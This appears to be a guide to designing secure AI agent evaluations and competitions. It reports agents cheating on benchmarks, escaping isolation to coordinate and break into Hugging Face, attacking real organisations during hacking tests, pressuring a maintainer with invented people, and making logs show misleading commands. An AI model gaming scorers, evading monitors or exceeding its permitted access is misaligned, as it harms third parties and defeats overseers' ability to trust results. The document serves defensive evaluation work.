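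Such flaws are common. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's agent scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving any tasks. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* (ddkang) describes a programming benchmark, SWE-Lancer, that stored its test files so insecurely that an agent could overwrite them and pass every test.

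The Berkeley team built its agent to cheat, but ordinary agents sometimes cheat too. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's records of past tests for cheating. In some runs the agent had found the answer, for example in an online walkthrough, and in others it had satisfied the scoring program without doing the task. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded by cheating. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench the figure was at least 4.8%, because agents got credit for crashing a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Cheating at that rate would raise a true score of 20% to nearly 25%.

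Attempts to cheat seem to be more common than successes. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often left it out. Testers therefore can't rely on asking the agent. AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing a score.

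Most benchmarks rely on the agent to follow the rules. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that the test environment must be more secure than the target and should enforce the rules itself, by isolating the agent, storing the answers where the agent can't reach them, and checking how it completed the task.

They also recommend canaries, which are hidden random values that an honest agent has no reason to read. The hinge tester could leave a file giving a false budget of £13,417. If a supplier's agent names that figure, it has been reading files instead of negotiating, and the tester can discard its score. A canary catches only agents that use the hidden value, so the tester should also pay someone to try to cheat before the test opens.

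### Contents that go out of date

CyberGym has 1,507 known software flaws and Cybench has 40 challenges. As developers fix the flaws and people publish explanations, newer models can score well by remembering the answers. New kinds of attack also appear that the benchmarks don't include. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that researchers used some intrusion-detection datasets for over a decade, although the data had become obsolete within two years. They also suspect that a model familiar with the usual test format may do better even if it has never seen the questions, but they have not tested this.

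Ageing can also lower scores. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and some of the websites it uses changed after its designers wrote the checks. According to ddkang, the checks then marked correct actions as wrong, which understated agents' performance by 28 percentage points.

Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things. Organisers could run new rounds every few months, or generate tasks from databases of newly disclosed flaws. Agents could also write the tasks, but if they share blind spots with the agents under test, the tasks won't cover them. Tests on live systems would be the most current, but they are hard to repeat and could do damage. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest combining a stable set of tasks with a changing one.

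To compare results across years, the tester also needs to run an old copy of the tool on the new attacks. Suppose last year's hinge filter stopped 90% of last year's attacks but stops only 80% of this year's, while this year's filter stops 84% of this year's. The new filter is better, and the attacks have become harder. Without the old copy, the tester would see only the fall from 90% to 84%, and the filter would seem to have got worse.

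### Uncertainty while the test runs

Testers repeat runs because the same agent can behave differently each time. Agents also write code during a test, and that code can contain mistakes. In an example from Abdelnabi and colleagues, an agent writes a program to look for flaws in a target, but its own program crashes and the benchmark counts the crash as a discovery. Scores can also mislead when agents use outside information, because an agent that looks up the answer online gets the same score as one that works it out.

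Their remedy is to record what code the agent runs, which files and tools it uses, and where its information comes from. If a supplier's agent names the hinge budget, the tester should be able to find the messages that revealed it. If there are none, the agent may have guessed or cheated. The recording has to run outside the agent's environment so that the agent can't alter it.

### Agents that cheated together

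In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

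Impossible tasks were a major cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Published scoring code also contributed, because some agents read ExploitGym's paper and code online and worked out how to produce the right answers without exploiting anything. They believed the scorer would also check how they got the answers, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after getting them. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the extra attacks could not have improved the agents' scores.

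OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to ExploitGym agents, but OpenAI reports that the on-call team advised against stopping the run. The company already had monitors that read models' reasoning but did not use them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in mind.

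The two investigations also show why a transcript alone is not enough to establish what an agent did. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had at some point made it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both could be right, because a log can accurately record a misleading command. A separate record of network traffic and file changes would help.

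Once agents share tricks between runs, the tester can also no longer count the runs as independent trials.

Removing the message board may not be enough if agents can see one another's work another way. In Vaid's experiments with faulty programming tests, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the shared record then cheated. Telling agents that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance only reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Organisers should therefore delete cheats from any record that other agents can read, not just label them as rejected.

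An honest agent's warning to its team about a cheat worked better when it came early. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet accepted or rejected the cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning if the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

Cheating also carried over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so starting each scored run with a fresh agent is safer.

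In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules, so the spread of cheating seems to depend heavily on the task. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems that honest code could not pass. The rates could be quite different among agents that negotiate.

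### Tests that reached real companies

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments run by Irregular gave them access. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

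The organisers made several mistakes:

- They relied on the environment's configuration and did not check that it really blocked the internet.
- Nobody monitored the runs live, although each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.
- The instructions stated that there was no internet access but did not forbid using it. They also did not say which systems the agent could attack.
- One fictional target had the same name as a real company.
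- In some runs the agent could not reach its intended target, so it looked for others.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September, it had learned more and concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about evidence that the systems were real. In a simulation of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Correct network settings would have prevented the original incidents but would not have changed how the models behave when a setting is wrong.

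Anthropic also found that one type of monitor would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. A monitor should therefore check what the agent connects to as well as read its explanations.

The UK institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the attempt failed. AISI had judged open access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI's general security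 monitoring caught the activity, but the institute had no monitor specifically for the evaluation.

In all these tests, the organisers switched off some of the models' normal safeguards to measure what they could do. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. The furniture maker's own agent should run with its normal safeguards, since the buyer will use it that way. Attacking agents may need their safeguards switched off, because real attackers can remove them. Those agents need the strictest isolation.

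### Cheating by entrants

People who enter a competition have reasons to attack it. ARIA's list of threats to its Arena includes fake leaderboard accounts, theft of rivals' strategies, denial of service and sandbox escape.

Fake accounts give a team more chances to be lucky. Suppose a team enters the same buyer's agent under 20 names, and each copy leaks its budget in 5% of negotiations on average. If each plays 100 negotiations, there is a 53% chance that at least one copy leaks at most once. The team can then advertise a 1% leak rate. It could also enter suppliers designed to lose to its buyer. Identity checks and randomly assigned opponents make both tricks harder. Retesting the leading agents in new negotiations before paying the prize removes most of the benefit of luck, even if the identity checks fail.

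Teams can steal each other's strategies most easily when they share infrastructure. OpenAI's agents first noticed one another through a shared service for downloading software, which did not keep its users' activity separate. Giving each team its own storage and credentials would help, as would delaying the release of transcripts. Each team could also put a unique random phrase in its agent's private notes. If a rival's agent produces the phrase, the organisers know the notes have leaked.

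Competitions need a rule for crashes that teams can't exploit through denial of service. If the organisers replay every match that crashes, a losing team can crash its match to get another chance. If they count a crash as a loss for the agent that stopped responding, a rival can win by overloading it. The organisers therefore need to limit how much each team can send and keep records that show who caused a crash. Such limits are useful even when nobody is trying to cheat. For example, heavy use by agents took one of OpenAI's shared services offline on 4 July.

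ARIA does not intend the Arena to host entrants' agents. That should keep most of the entrants' code off its machines and so reduce the risk of sandbox escape. However, if an agent misbehaves, the organisers can probably only disconnect it, not inspect it or shut it down. ARIA has said it may consider sharing liability with the Arena's operator for harm caused by entrants.

### Publishing attacks or keeping them secret

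If the tester of the hinge filter publishes the attacks, anyone can repeat the test and dispute the result. But the filter's maker can also train it on those attacks until it stops them and few others. Secret attacks stay useful for longer, but buyers have to trust whoever holds them.

Publishing a test does not guarantee that others can repeat it. Baek and colleagues caution that the materials released with the 22 attack studies they examined may be incomplete or may not run, and that releasing materials does not show that anyone has reproduced the results.

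| Approach | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out set: some attacks stay secret | Shows whether a tool has been tuned to the public attacks | Attacks can leak each time someone uses them |
| Delayed release: publish after a fixed time | Gives makers time to repair weaknesses, then lets others check the result | The tested version may no longer be available |
| Regular renewal: replace some attacks each round | Limits the value of memorising old attacks | Costs money, and makes scores harder to compare |
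| Trusted holder: an outside body keeps the attacks and runs the tests | Lets several makers take the same secret test | Buyers depend on the holder's competence and independence |

A held-out set is most informative if the tester divides the attacks at random between the public set and the secret one. Suppose a filter stops 98% of 200 public attacks and 85% of 200 secret ones. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the maker has probably tuned the filter to the public set, perhaps without meaning to. The 85% is the better guide for a buyer.

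Keeping attacks secret is difficult if the filter runs on its maker's servers, because the test sends the attacks to the maker. The tester could ask for a copy to run locally, or get the maker to agree not to store or study the test messages. If neither is possible, the tester should treat each secret attack as public after using it.

METR's investigation of OpenAI shows the difficulties of relying on a trusted outsider. METR took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where noted. METR also acknowledges that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators affected some of its editing decisions. It stands by its findings, and its openness makes them easier to assess. However, an outsider trusted to keep a test's attacks secret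 could face the same pressure.

If the holder publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret test set before testing begins, anyone can confirm after the set's release that nobody changed it. The fingerprint cannot show that the attacks in the set were fair or that the holder kept them secret from every tool maker.

For the hinge filter, combining all four approaches seems best. The tester could publish half the attacks for practice and give the rest to an outside holder. After each round, the filter's maker would have 30 days to fix it before the holder published the used attacks and replaced them. A small secret set could stay the same for several years to make comparisons easier, as long as it is run only on local copies.

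### A checklist before launch

Several of these checks come from the rules for outside testers in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The rest follow from the failures above.

1. Block internet access by default, and check the block before every evaluation. If agents need outside services, allow only the ones on a list.
2. Ask the model under test to try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. Then pay for an attempt to cheat the scoring program.
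3. Confirm that every task has a solution within the rules, and let agents report a broken task without losing points.
4. State which targets and actions are allowed. Write limits as instructions, such as "do not use the internet", and make sure that no fictional company has a real company's name.
5. Give each run its own storage and credentials, and start it with a fresh agent unless memory is part of the test.
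6. Place canaries near the answers, and keep records where agents can't change them.
7. Run a live monitor that knows the rules and ends any run that breaks them.
8. Decide who can stop the test, and how quickly they must act. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
9. Run an agent that does nothing. It should get no credit for completed purchases, however well it keeps the budget secret.
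10. Publish the rules on crashes, repeat entries and multiple accounts before anyone enters.
11. Publish the fingerprint of the secret attacks, the date of their release and the schedule for replacing them.
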